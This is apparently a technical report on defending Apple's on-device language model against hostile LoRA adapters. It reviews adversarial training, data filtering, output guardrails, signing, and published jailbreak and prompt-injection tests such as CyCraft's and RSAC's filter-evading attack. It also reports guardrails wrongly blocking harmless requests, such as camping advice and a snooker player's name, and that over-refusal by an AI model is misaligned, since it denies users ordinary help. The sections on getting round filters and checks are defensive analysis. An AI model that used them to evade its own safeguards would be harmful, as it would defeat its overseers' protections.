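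Safe LoRA and its successors require a copy of the model from before safety tuning. Apple has that version of its own model, but an outside developer may not. The model's maker is therefore best placed to repair an adapter, after receiving it from the developer and before distributing it. Repair changes the file and so invalidates any signature the developer added, which means the maker would need to sign the new version.

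A platform that runs the repair on every file doesn't need the attacker's consent, but the repair depends on the attacker not having planned for it. Arazzi and colleagues do not claim that it stops a publisher who has a copy of the translator and designs an adapter to survive the repair. The device owner can also bypass the repair by loading the original file.

### Training the base model against hostile adapters

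If the shared base model keeps refusing harmful requests even with a hostile adapter loaded, every copy of the model has that protection, and a device owner cannot skip it. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026) tried to create such a model in *AntiDote* by training it against an opponent that generates adapters.

The opponent is a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. It takes as input the language model's internal state while the model processes a harmful request, and produces a LoRA adapter intended to make the model answer. Training alternates between strengthening the opponent and holding it fixed while the language model learns to prefer the safe answer even with the hostile adapter loaded. Because the opponent keeps changing, the model can't specialise against one fixed attack.

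In mathematical terms, the defence looks for base weights θ that make the following quantity as small as possible:

the maximum, over all changes A, of H(A(θ))

- A is a change that an attacker could make to the weights, such as adding an adapter.
- A(θ) is the changed model.
- H measures how strongly that model prefers harmful answers to safe ones.

A second condition limits how much performance on ordinary tasks may fall. Computing the true maximum would require a complete attack, with its own training run, for every small step of the defence. The hypernetwork is a substitute that needs less computation, because it produces a hostile adapter in one pass. To preserve ordinary skills, the team separately trained the model on general tasks with the hostile adapter removed.

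Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights against 52 attacks. They report that it was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier defences and reduced performance on tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics by less than 0.5%. Its score for harmful output was up to 78% lower than that of models with only ordinary fine-tuning. They also say that developers could still train the protected models for harmless tasks without losing accuracy, which matters for a base model meant to carry adapters.

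The "up to" figures are best cases. The 52 attacks include some that use clever wording or manipulate the model's internal state, so the total is weak evidence about adapters in particular. It also doesn't account for the effort put into each attack. The team assumes an attacker with no limit on training, which no experiment can test. The hypernetwork creates its adapter in a single pass, but a real attacker can train one for days, check the result and try again.

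In AntiDote, the protective changes are themselves a LoRA adapter. If a phone maker shipped them as a separate file, someone could remove the protection by leaving that file out, so the maker would have to merge them into the base weights before release. Even that would achieve little for a popular open-weight model if the unprotected original remained available for download. A closed model such as Apple's has no such public copy, which makes it a better candidate for this kind of training.

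### Earlier resistance and later attacks

AntiDote builds on TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that the attacks fail. Sanyal and colleagues object that these simulations take a lot of computation and that the resulting models lose general ability.

TAR's history also shows why such results should be read cautiously. Its inventors reported safeguards that survived hundreds of weight updates during hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* found that modest changes to the attacker's training set-up could defeat the protection. A base model that has withstood 52 attacks may therefore fall to a variation on one of them. The defender has to anticipate every variation, because once one attacker makes a working adapter, others can download it.

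### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Some researchers have filtered the most dangerous subjects out of the pre-training text because an adapter removes refusals more easily than it adds knowledge. An adapter that stops the model from refusing would then expose little that is useful to an attacker, who would have to teach the model the missing subject from scratch.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on text without material that could help someone create a biological threat. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. They showed no measured loss of unrelated abilities. Apple suggests 5,000 or more examples for training a complex adapter. At 500 tokens each, one pass through 5,000 examples would cover 2.5 million tokens, less than 1% of the amount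 in that experiment.

Pre-training text has to be filtered before the model is trained, so only the model's maker can do it. Filtering needs no cooperation from anyone who later loads an adapter, but mistakes are hard to fix because correcting the filter could mean training the model again. Apple already filters its pre-training text, but cautiously.

Filtering works only for subjects the maker removed from the training data, so an adapter could still make a filtered model write abuse or fraudulent messages. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were also able to use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool, so an app developer could get round the filter without further training.

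## Safety filters that run outside the adapted model

The defences described so far act on the adapter file or the base model. A safety filter checks the text and has its own weights, so someone who controls only the adapter can change the answers that reach the filter, but not how the filter classifies them.

A hostile adapter still increases the number of harmful answers that reach the filter, so more get through. Suppose a model refuses 95 of every 100 harmful requests and a filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers the model writes. Five harmful answers reach the filter, and an average of 0.5 get through. If an adapter cuts refusals from 95 to 1, 99 harmful answers reach the same filter and about 10 get through, roughly 20 times as many.

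These figures are invented, and a real filter's catch rate would not stay fixed at 90%. A well-tuned model mostly fails on disguised requests, which are also hard for a filter to catch. With the adapter loaded, the model also answers blunt requests, and the filter should catch a larger share of those.

### Apple's two layers

Apple trains its model to be cautious and also uses guardrails to check the model's input and output. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, explains that the input check covers the developer's standing instructions, the user's prompts and any tool calls. The output check is meant to block harmful answers even when someone words a prompt to get past the input check. Apple compares the arrangement to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up.

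Apple asks developers to add their own safety layers. They can write safety rules into the instructions, let users choose from a list of built-in prompts, or add a keyword list or a classifier. An adapter could weaken the instructions, because they work only if the model obeys them. Apple trained the model to prioritize instructions over prompts, and that training is in the weights that an adapter adjusts. The prompt list, keyword list and classifier are outside the model, so an adapter doesn't change them.

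When a guardrail blocks something, the app receives an error instead of an answer, so a tester can usually tell a block by the guardrail from a refusal by the model.

### Guardrails and developers' adapters in version 26

Apple's documentation does not state outright whether the guardrails kept running when an app loaded a custom adapter. Apple's training guide doesn't mention them.

Judging by the programming interface, the guardrails probably stayed on when an adapter was loaded, and a developer had to relax them deliberately. In version 26, one call created the model from an adapter and a guardrail setting, and *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Reference*, a third-party guide, also lists the two together. The setting would have been pointless there if loading an adapter switched the filters off. According to Apple's reference for its Python tools, the guardrails are at their default level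 unless the developer chooses otherwise, although that page covers the model without a custom adapter.

A permissive setting, meant for apps that transform existing text, such as a news reader that summarises articles, can replace the default guardrails. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer recommends it as a way to "turn the guardrails off" for summaries, but warns that the model may still refuse. *Safety and Best Practices*, a developer's guide, says the setting does not disable safety. It says sensitive input no longer causes an error by itself, but the model can still decline the request. The setting affects only plain text, so the default guardrails still apply when an app asks for an answer in a fixed structure.

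Under the permissive setting, much of the remaining protection for plain text comes from the model's own refusals, which a hostile adapter removes. An app developer chose both the adapter and the setting, so they could probably have weakened both the refusals and the guardrails without tampering with the operating system. An outside attacker who replaced only the adapter file could not have weakened both, because the app's code determines the guardrail setting.

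### Two processes in macOS 27

Apple has published little about how the guardrails run. The most detailed description is in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026). Simon recorded which files a MacBook Pro running macOS 27 read, how much memory each process used and what appeared in the system log. He did not open any model files or take any software apart, so his account is one outsider's inference from these records and the names in them.

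He found that apps never reach the model directly. Instead, a system service passes each request to two separate processes. The main process runs the large language model. The safety process holds a safety classifier and an image guard, each with 300 million weights, and their names suggest that they screen the request. Shortly after a long request, the two processes together used 2.0 GiB of memory, including 0.7 GiB for the safety process.

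The safety models also have their own tokenizer, which splits text into fragments for a model to process. Simon notes that Apple can update the safety models without touching the main model. The separate tokenizer suggests that they work from the text and not from the main model's internal state. Krishna and colleagues' side network, by contrast, takes its input from the base model's internal signals, which an adapter could alter. A filter that works only from text uses more memory, but an adapter can't interfere with it by altering those signals.

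Each of these safety models is small. The main model uses 1 to 4 billion weights at a time, and a 300-million-weight classifier is about 8% to 30% of that size. Its smaller size saves computation but may reduce accuracy.

Simon could tell less about the output checks. The log contains the names of a text sanitizer, a list of forbidden output tokens and an output safety configuration, but it does not show which process runs them. If the main output check were a list of forbidden tokens, it would be a much weaker obstacle to a hostile adapter than a second classifier, because the same meaning could pass in other words. Apple says that guardrails protect the output, which could describe either kind of check.

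### CyCraft's tests in 2025

CyCraft, a Taiwanese security company, tested Apple's model and filters together on the first beta of macOS 26 in June 2025. CyCraft's *A First Look* begins with 2,280 jailbreak prompts, which use indirect wording to get answers a model should refuse. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each reply from 0 (the attack worked) to 1 (it failed), and an error from the guardrails counted as 1. Apple's system averaged 99.5%. Among the other models tested, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 92.9% and a DeepSeek reasoning model averaged 98.6%.

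The comparison favors Apple's model, because CyCraft describes no filters around the other models. In most cases, the guardrails blocked the prompt before Apple's model produced anything, so the 99.5% mainly measures the filters, and the test gives no refusal rate for the model alone. It does suggest that a hostile adapter would have made little difference to most of these prompts while the default filters were on.

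The filters did less well against prompt injection, in which a user enters text meant to override the developer's rules. Apple's system resisted 70.4% of 196 attempts, so about 58 succeeded. The Qwen model and GPT-4.1 nano did about as well, at 69.5% each, while Llama resisted 55.1%. An injection need not contain anything violent or obscene, so a filter for sensitive content has little to detect. When CyCraft followed Apple's advice to write important rules in capital letters, resistance rose to 76.0%, or about 11 more attempts, though chance may explain part of the gain. The gain also depends on the model obeying its instructions, so an adapter might undo it.

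In a final experiment, CyCraft had another language model repeatedly rewrite each of 50 harmful requests in response to the replies. The system blocked or refused most of them, but people at the company judged that 13 of the 50 runs (26%) had produced technical detail that somebody could plausibly misuse, and that another five were borderline. The rewritten requests no longer asked openly for harm, and some of the answers would be acceptable in a legitimate setting, so the 26% reflects a judgement about ambiguous cases and is not a clean attack success rate.

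All this comes from a company that sells AI security, and it covers pre-release software that Apple has since changed more than once.

### RSAC's attack on both layers

A later attack was much more successful. Researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA Conference on computer security, tried to make Apple's on-device model produce a result they chose. Their paper, *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, reports that they succeeded with 76 of 100 random prompts. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 8 percentage points.

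The attack combined two techniques. One made the model carry out the attacker's task despite its training, and the other disguised text so that the filters did not recognise it. RSAC found no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice. It told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025, and Apple built protections into version 26.4 of its operating systems, so the 76% figure no longer applies to up-to-date devices. RSAC does not report whether Apple changed the model, the filters or both.

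The people at risk were users of apps that gave the model access to their data. RSAC names a fitness app and a video editor as examples, and estimates that 100,000 to 1 million people were already using vulnerable apps. It based the estimate on the number of app reviews, assuming that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one.

Neither CyCraft nor RSAC loaded a custom adapter, so Apple's protections can fail even when every file on the device is genuine. Perfect verification of every adapter would not have stopped RSAC's attack. For an outside attacker, swapping an adapter is often harder than a prompt attack, which needs only text that reaches the model through an app.

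RSAC needed two techniques. A hostile adapter could replace the first, because a model that no longer refuses does not have to be tricked into answering, but the attacker would still need a way past the filters.

### Harmless text that the filters block

Filters strict enough to stop most attacks also stop some ordinary uses. In the forum thread on restrictive guardrails, the developer of a news app reports that the system rejected mainstream political coverage and any article about someone's death. Another developer, working on an offline assistant for campers, had more than half of their prompts blocked, including ones about purifying water and where to pitch a tent. In the third beta of version 26, a question about the capital of France triggered the guardrails, but the same question about the fictional country Gondor got an answer. The next beta fixed this. An Apple engineer apologised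 for the false alarms and asked developers to send examples.

Similar complaints continued with iOS 27. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer testing the beta describes an app that answers questions about professional snooker players. The on-device system blocked a simple question about Judd Trump, apparently because of his surname. The permissive setting fixed this for plain text, but the default guardrails still applied to the structured answers the app needed for its player cards and tables.

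These reports don't measure how often the filters raise false alarms, because people post on a forum when something goes wrong, and most of them wrote about test versions. Some errors may not come from the filters. *How to fix guardRailViolationError with Foundation Models on XCode 26* (2025) describes a guardrail error that appeared because the model's files were missing. The developer's Mac was set to American English and Siri to Australian English, and matching the two started the download and removed the error.

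Even so, false alarms affect safety, because they give honest developers a reason to weaken the filters. The Apple engineer's main suggestion for news summaries was the permissive setting. Another developer's app categorises and summarises whatever its users import. When the developer tried it on a personal journal, the filters blocked a passage about a violent crime against a friend, and the developer considered switching to a downloaded model whenever the filters blocked something. Either change would leave users with less protection than the default, although nobody had a harmful aim. Training an adapter would not have helped these developers with blocked prompts, since the filter's decision does not depend on the main model's weights.

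### What a filter can catch after a swap

An adapter doesn't change the request, so the input filter should still block any plainly harmful question it blocked with the original adapter. But some requests that pass the input filter are ones the model would once have refused and now answers. Only the output filter can still block these answers, and whether it does depends on what they look like.

A good classifier should be able to recognize harmful answers if the adapter only removes refusals and the model answers in ordinary English. Several of the adapter experiments support this indirectly, because they used safety classifiers to judge the answers. With both of Ding's colluding adapters loaded, Llama Guard labelled nearly all the answers to one set of harmful requests as unsafe. The same kind of filter on the model's output would have blocked those answers. This result does not carry over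 directly to Apple's filters, which may be smaller and use different categories.

A change of format can accidentally confuse a classifier, as Llama Guard's false alarms over single-letter answers showed. An unfamiliar style could also let a harmful answer through, particularly if the classifier relies on typical wording. Apple's filters appear sensitive to wording too. One developer in the forum thread solved a blocking problem by asking the model to summarise "the text" instead of "the content".

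Apple says that it uses "language-specific guardrail models", and its engineer told developers that the device's locale, its language and region setting, influences the guardrails. If the system chooses a filter by locale, an adapter that made the model answer in another language could cause its output to be checked by a filter trained for the wrong language. If the system instead detects the language of each answer or applies several filters, switching languages would be much less effective. Apple does not say which method it uses. Small models also write poorly in languages that were rare in their training data, which limits this attack.

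Disguised output is probably the most serious weakness, and RSAC's result is the closest evidence for it. Before version 26.4, RSAC got text past Apple's filters in most trials by using the prompt to change the text's form. An adapter could in principle make the model disguise its output by default, even when the prompt looks innocent. It is uncertain how well this would work on a small model. Li and colleagues could not use adapters to teach small models one complicated hidden behaviour, and if the model garbles the disguised text, the attacker can't use it.

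The defender can convert text to a standard form before checking it, or train the filter on disguised examples. Because the filter is separate, Apple can do this without retraining the main model. But each fix covers disguises that somebody has already discovered, and Apple's fix for RSAC's attack reached users months after the report.

Some harmful answers contain nothing that a content filter would recognise, in any language or form. Apple's guardrails look for sensitive material such as violence, self-harm and adult sexual content, according to CyCraft. An adapter could leave a fraud warning out of an email summary, or recommend one company's product whatever the user asks, and do either in polite language. Lelle's poisoned adapters caused harm just by labelling a hostile prompt "harmless". To catch that, a filter would have to compare the answer with the original text and check whether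 it was correct.

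## What Apple's adapter checks have been observed to enforce

Filters can miss some of what a hostile adapter does, so it matters whether the device would load it at all. The only loading requirement in Apple's documents was that a developer's adapter match the base model's version. Other evidence comes from developers who hit errors in version 26 and from people who read system logs and file lists. Simon notes that Apple's licence forbids reverse-engineering its software, so these observers mostly had to infer checks from their effects.

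### The base signature

In August 2025, developers testing the fourth beta of macOS 26 trained an adapter that the system rejected as incompatible with the current base model. They read the code of Apple's toolkit and found that it wrote the same value, called the base signature, into every adapter it exported. They reported that when an app loaded an adapter, the system compared this value with its own model's value and returned an error if the two differed.

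Despite its name, the base signature is a compatibility identifier that lets a device reject an adapter made for another version of the base model. It does not prove who made the adapter, because any member of Apple's developer programme could download the toolkit that contained the signature, and its value was the same for all of them. Nor does it prove that the adapter is safe, since an adapter trained on recipes and one trained on harmful answers would carry the same signature if both came from the same toolkit. The value was fixed in advance and did not depend on the adapter's weights, so it could not be used to detect changes made to them after export.

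The evidence about the toolkit is strong, since any member could read the same code, but it is weaker for the operating system, because the developers saw only an error message that did not include the value the system expected. In *Reply to Foundation Models Adapter Training Toolkit v0.2.0* (2025), another developer wrote that a workaround had fixed the same failure, so an outdated label may not have caused it.

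### Errors that look like security checks

Some adapters failed to load for trivial reasons. In *Foundation model adapter assets are invalid*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer trained an adapter on Apple's own sample data, and the sixth beta of macOS 26 rejected it as invalid because its name contained a hyphen. Apple had meant the toolkit to prevent such names, but the download lacked the fix until Apple added it. The word "invalid" alone could be misread to mean that the Mac had detected an untrusted file.

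One case on iOS remained unsolved. In *Adapter Problem* (2026), a developer posting as alex_und3r described an adapter that worked on a physical device when the app opened it as a local file. When the app instead downloaded the adapter from Apple's servers through TestFlight, it got an error that no compatible adapter existed, even though the system's own compatibility test had passed the downloaded package. An Apple engineer suspected that the app was requesting the adapter before the download had finished, but the error remained after the developer changed the code to wait. Apple's last reply only repeated that it had ended support for adapters.

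The download might have failed because of a stricter check that local files don't face, but a bug or a packaging mistake would also explain it. The developer's package name ended in 9799725, the first seven characters of the base signature from the previous August. The same label may therefore have stayed in use from the beta into 2026, which is another reason to doubt that an outdated label caused the beta failure.

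The successful local tests are more informative than the errors. Macs and at least one iOS device ran adapters taken directly from developers' own computers. Apple had not reviewed those files, and the toolkit could produce them without sending them to Apple, so Apple evidently did not have to approve an adapter before it could load locally. This fits Apple's rule that local tests needed no entitlement. The tests are not evidence about released apps, for which Apple may have added a check at download.

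### Copies in a protected folder

In April 2026, developers in the forum thread *SystemLanguageModel.Adapter leaks ~100MB of irrecoverable APFS disk space per call* found that macOS copied loaded adapters into a folder that even an administrator could not read in normal use. They also found that the Mac's owner could reach the folder from recovery mode.

Developers found the folder because they were losing disk space. One had run an adapter several hundred times in a test and eventually counted 1,684 copies of about 160 megabytes each, or roughly 269 gigabytes. A second developer saw the same copying on another Mac with an earlier release of version 26. This is the best-supported finding about how version 26 handled developers' adapters, because two developers observed it independently and the counted copies account for nearly all the missing space.

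The restriction on the folder comes from System Integrity Protection, a macOS feature that limits what even an administrator can change while the system is running. This should make the copies harder for malicious software to tamper with. It constrains the owner much less, because the owner can start the Mac in another mode. The restriction also protected only the copies, since the original file stayed wherever the developer had put it.

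The developers in the thread counted and deleted the copies, but none of them tested whether macOS would accept an altered one. The system might compare each copy with a stored fingerprint before using it, or it might rely entirely on restricting access to the folder. Loading the same adapter twice produced two folders with unrelated names, so the names were not fingerprints of the contents, though the system could have stored a fingerprint elsewhere. The system also made a new copy each time a program loaded the adapter. If it never read the old copies again, altering one would have had no effect.

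These observations all come from Macs. The thread includes no iPhone tests, and iPhone owners can't browse protected system folders from recovery mode as Mac owners can.

### Seals on Apple's own models

Evidence of integrity checks is much better for the models that Apple installs. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025), an article on a technical Mac blog, describes the start-up log of a Mac running macOS 15.5. About 14 seconds after the file system started, macOS began attaching 23 sealed disk images, which Apple calls cryptexes. One held security certificates, and most of the others held AI models. Together they took up 7.2 gigabytes, and attaching them took 0.78 seconds.

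The log shows macOS performing two checks on an image. It first validated the image and its manifest, a signed description of what the image should be. It then checked the root hash, a fingerprint of the image's entire file system, so changing any file inside should produce a mismatch. According to the log, this second check is required.

Judging by their file names, the sealed images included the 3-billion-weight base model, a language guardrail and several draft models. The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026) lists 28 images for macOS 26.2. The new ones include a draft model whose name refers to the programming interface that outside developers use. The language guardrail's image is no longer listed. Apple may have moved the guardrail into another package, since the 26.2 list includes a base model with 300 million weights, the same size as the safety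 models that Simon later found in macOS 27.

No name on either list identifies an adapter. Apple's feature adapters may be inside images named for something else, or they may reach the Mac separately and be protected differently. The seals are therefore good evidence about the base model but only indirect evidence about adapters.

The log also records successful checks on genuine files. The blog's observations did not include an altered image, so they don't show whether macOS would reject one, though it would be a serious and surprising fault if a required fingerprint check ignored a mismatch.

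Apple uses the same kind of packaging on its phones. The Eclectic Light Company's *Boot disk structure in macOS, iOS and iPadOS, and AI cryptexes* (2025) draws on start-up logs from a Mac mini, an iPhone 15 Pro and an iPad Pro, all with Apple's AI features switched on. A later post, *Last Week on My Mac* (2025), describes the 23 images as supporting those features on all three systems. However, the line-by-line record of the two checks comes from a Mac.

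### Research on secrecy

Security researchers have published more on whether outsiders can read Apple's model files than on whether a device would accept altered ones. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang and Asante (2026) collected 1,137 Core ML files (Apple's format for machine-learning models) from iPhone, iPad, Mac and Apple TV software. These were small models for jobs such as spam filtering and battery prediction, not the shared language model. In 368 of the files, they found exposed learned weights with no encryption they could recognise.

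Mac users found readable files in Apple's AI model folder as early as 2024, when Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* passed on a report of what appeared to be Apple's background prompts. Being able to read these files does not show that anyone could change them and have the system use the changed versions, because an unencrypted file can still have a seal that detects changes.

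In a result more relevant to loading, Agyemang and Asante found that one of Apple's own models, for recognising hand gestures, crashed a system library on all four attempts on a Mac with an M2 chip. They reproduced the crash on macOS 27.0 and traced it to code that read through the weights with no visible check on where to stop. Because the file came from Apple, verifying its origin would not have prevented the crash. A system that accepts model files from outsiders also needs software that can read a malformed file safely.

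### An entitlement and a tool that goes around it

No outside test has shown what happens when a released app tries to load a custom adapter without the adapter entitlement. The nearest evidence concerns a different entitlement, which covers Apple's server system, Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute* limits that entitlement to members of its small-business programme whose apps have had fewer than 2 million first-time downloads.

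In July 2026, the developer Guilherme Rambo published a package that let ordinary Mac apps use the restricted model without the entitlement. *TwoMillionKit* (2026), a post on the Apple-focused blog Daring Fireball, reports that the package passes an app's requests to a tool that comes with macOS 27. Rambo had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write the package. It does not work in sandboxed apps, which the system confines to their own files and a limited set of other resources. Apple requires Mac App Store apps to be sandboxed, so they can't use it.

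Rambo's package used Apple's own tool, which already had access to the model, so it did not forge a permission or break a signature. Apple gives the tool to everyone with macOS 27. In sadaotokuyama's forum thread *Is Small Business Program enrollment (incl. banking/tax info) really required*, a developer asked about the entitlement, and Apple's staff suggested the tool for light testing and said that it reached exactly the same model. The remaining barrier is legal. The tool's terms, which a developer quotes in *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, forbid programs from using Apple's models "except as expressly permitted". A company with a product to protect has reason to obey that clause, but no technical check enforces it.

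In the peer-reviewed study *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit for owners willing to weaken their machines. They sent their own requests to Private Cloud Compute from a Mac with system protections switched off, and used a special research device from Apple for their iPhone analysis. They advise against running a Mac this way unless it is set aside for research and holds no private data. Apple's servers still enforced daily limits on their requests, because changing the Mac did not alter the server's rules. An adapter on the device has no such remote check unless Apple adds one.

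These cases suggest that an entitlement can keep an unapproved feature out of App Store apps, where Apple inspects the permissions and requires the sandbox, but that it is a weaker barrier for someone running their own software on their own Mac. They are limited evidence about adapters, because both were about access to a model, not about loading a different adapter into it. They also give no reason to think that the owner of an ordinary iPhone could get around an entitlement in the same way.

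### Apple's adapters in macOS 27

Apple closed the adapter route to developers in version 27 but still uses adapters itself. On his MacBook Pro, Simon found that the main process loads the base model with a small adapter for the current task. Apps that call the model through Apple's public framework also get an adapter, named for that interface. The developers of these apps did not choose that adapter and can't replace it through any supported route.

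The adapter had 28.7 mebibytes (about 30 megabytes) of changeable weights. Developers' adapters for version 26 were more than five times as large, though they were made for a different base model.

Apple's catalog of models on the same Mac lists a draft model for 135 use cases. These are not adapters, but the number suggests how finely Apple divides the work. Simon assumes that Apple retrains its adapters with each release of the operating system, and that it dropped developers' adapters because every update would have broken them. If he is right, Apple withdrew them for maintenance reasons, not safety. Apple has not confirmed his explanation.

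His file and log records are fairly strong evidence that adapters remain in use, but they cover one Mac and no iPhone. He also left the system's protections on and changed no files, so he did not test whether macOS 27 would detect a substituted adapter.

In *IQ Check* (2025), a Mac administrator posting as boberito reproduces the labels that an older copy of the catalog uses for the state of each model file. One is "available (sideloaded)". "Sideloaded" usually means installed outside the normal download, so the label suggests that Apple's software can recognise such files, perhaps for its own engineers' tests. The post gives no example of a sideloaded adapter and does not establish who could install one.

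## What signing and integrity checks can stop, attacker by attacker

Apple seals the base model it installs, but neither its documents nor outside observers have shown how its devices verify adapters. Phones and laptops already verify apps and operating systems with well-known methods. The same methods would work on adapters, so we can infer what a well-built check would stop and who could still load a hostile file.

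### From a file to a trusted key

Verification starts with a hash, a short number computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, whether the file is one sentence or a 160-megabyte adapter. Changing a single weight in the adapter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

The adapter's maker uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the hash. The device holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Before loading the adapter, the device recomputes the hash and checks the signature against it. If an attacker alters the file, its hash changes and the old signature fails the check. Only the holder of the private key can make a valid new one.

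A model or adapter often comes as several files, such as weights and settings. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, for signing these files together. The signer lists every file and its hash in a manifest, then signs the manifest. Software that requires every listed file to be present can detect missing files as well as altered ones. Signing each file separately would not reveal that somebody had deleted the adapter containing a feature's safety training.

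*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, describes the user's side. The user's software first checks whether the signer is trusted. It then verifies the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk, and accepts the model only if they all match. CoSAI also lets users check only the files they intend to load, which could miss a deleted adapter.

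These checks don't help if an attacker can edit the software that performs them, because they could replace the public key with their own or delete the comparison. Secure boot protects that software by verifying each program from the moment the device starts. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, an iPhone first runs code that was permanently written into the chip when it was made. That code contains Apple's public key and uses it to verify the next program, iBoot, which then verifies the core of the operating system. If iBoot fails its check, the owner has to connect the phone to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

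Secure boot covers an adapter only if the adapter is part of something the device has already verified. Otherwise, the operating system has to check it separately. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* requires a phone to verify all the code and data that belong to the Android version it is starting, and an adapter that an app downloads later is not part of that version. Even for the files of apps with special system privileges, the project's *Device Integrity* strongly recommends verification through the same chain but does not require it.

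### Proof of origin, not of good behaviour

CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind the signing format, slightly overstates the difficulty of detecting malicious models when he says in OpenSSF's podcast episode *Signing the Future* (2026) that users can't tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious and only find out by running it. Some screening experiments did recognise harmful adapters from their weights, but none did so reliably across models and attacks.

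Users also have to know whose signature to expect. Maruseac describes security researchers who published malicious Llama models on Hugging Face, alongside Meta's real ones, to show that users can't trust a model by its name. Such a publisher could sign a file with their own valid key. He also mentions interns who sabotaged colleagues' training runs by corrupting a saved copy of the model. A company that signs only the finished file would sign the sabotaged weights too. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible as well as at publication.

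Signatures can cover claims about a model as well as its files. CoSAI gives the example of a claim that a model achieved a particular score on a test. A tester could likewise sign the refusal rate of one base model with one adapter loaded, along with the hashes of both. Users would then know who reported the rate and that nobody had changed it, but the tester could still have lied or chosen an easy test. CoSAI's remedy is for users to stop trusting anyone whose claims turn out to be false.

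In July 2026, OpenSSF's format could hold only one such claim per signature file. Maruseac's group was designing a second version that would hold many. One proposal gave each claim its own line, but Maruseac acknowledged that someone could then delete a line, perhaps the one with a bad result.

Signing an adapter protects a device only if software on that device checks the signature. NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025, and Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, signs models as users upload them. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the signature each time a model is used. But over a year later, Maruseac still described automatic checks in PyTorch and other common model software as a future possibility.

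### Four gaps and their remedies

Even when the software checks signatures, an attacker may be able to misuse a validly signed file or bypass the check.

**An attacker can reinstall an old signed file.** If a maker finds that version 1 of an adapter answers harmful requests and replaces it with version 2, the signature on version 1 remains valid. A compatibility identifier would not block the old file if both versions fit the same base model. The standard remedy is rollback protection. Android phones use tamper-evident storage to record the newest system version they have run, and they do not start older ones. An adapter loader could keep a similar record.

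A stored record can be out of date. Apple illustrates this with numbered periods called security epochs. A computer whose record puts it in epoch 1 will accept software from epoch 2, even if the current epoch is 5. By default, a Mac with an Apple chip therefore requests a fresh signature from Apple's server when it prepares to install system software, and the server can refuse to sign anything outdated. Rollback protection can also prevent recovery from a failed update. An Android phone normally returns to its previous version, but the Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* warns that the phone can't do so if it has already recorded the new version as the minimum.

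**A genuine adapter in the wrong feature.** A maker might sign one adapter for fiction and another for email summaries, and train only the second to resist instructions hidden in an email. If an attacker gets the email feature to load the fiction adapter, every signature is still valid, but the feature loses that protection. To prevent this, the maker can include the intended feature and the base-model version in the signed manifest, and the loader can check them against the feature making the request. Apple's fresh signatures for Macs work similarly. Each includes the unique number of the chip it was issued for, so it does not work on another Mac. OpenSSF's format has a section for such custom information, but it was not yet supported in June 2025.

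**A hostile program can swap an adapter file after it has been checked** if software verifies the file on disk and loads it a moment later. CoSAI recommends checking again just before loading, which leaves less time for a swap. It is safer to copy the file into protected memory, then verify and use only that copy.

Android uses a hash tree for data too large to check all at once. It hashes each block of data, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until a single root hash remains. The phone checks a block against the tree every time it reads the block from storage, and doesn't use it if the check fails, so a program can't get around the check by changing a block after start-up.

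**Someone who controls the operating system**, such as the device's owner, can switch off the signature check by editing the loader to accept any file. A longer key or a better signature format doesn't prevent this. The check has to move somewhere that person doesn't control, either into protected hardware on the device or to a remote service that can reject requests.

### The outside attacker

Signing is most effective against an attacker who has neither the maker's private key nor control of the device. It blocks adapters replaced on a download server or altered on the way to the device. If the software also checks the signature each time it loads an adapter, signing blocks files swapped on the device's disk too. CoSAI says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. But a distributor could still withhold an update and keep supplying an older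 signed file, unless the device can check with the maker which version is current.

Some outside attackers have the device before its owner does. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers a reseller who replaces the built-in model before selling the device. Android's locking procedure gives buyers of used phones some protection. Locking the phone erases its data. If it then starts without a warning, the buyer can be confident that it is running the manufacturer's software, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*.

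An attacker who can't forge a signature can still steal the private key, tamper with the adapter before the maker signs it, or publish a hostile adapter under their own name and persuade people to install it. They can also leave the adapter alone and attack through the prompt, as RSAC did with genuine files.

Owners give up very little for this protection, because they don't want the outsider's file either. The maker has most of the extra work, particularly guarding its private key. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, which issues short-lived certificates so that signers don't have to protect a key for years.

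### The app developer

A developer who wants to ship a hostile adapter can sign it, because the key is the developer's own. But if the adapter turns out to be harmful, the app store can prove which developer signed it and withdraw the app. Signing also protects honest developers, because someone who breaks into a developer's server can't pass off an altered adapter as the original.

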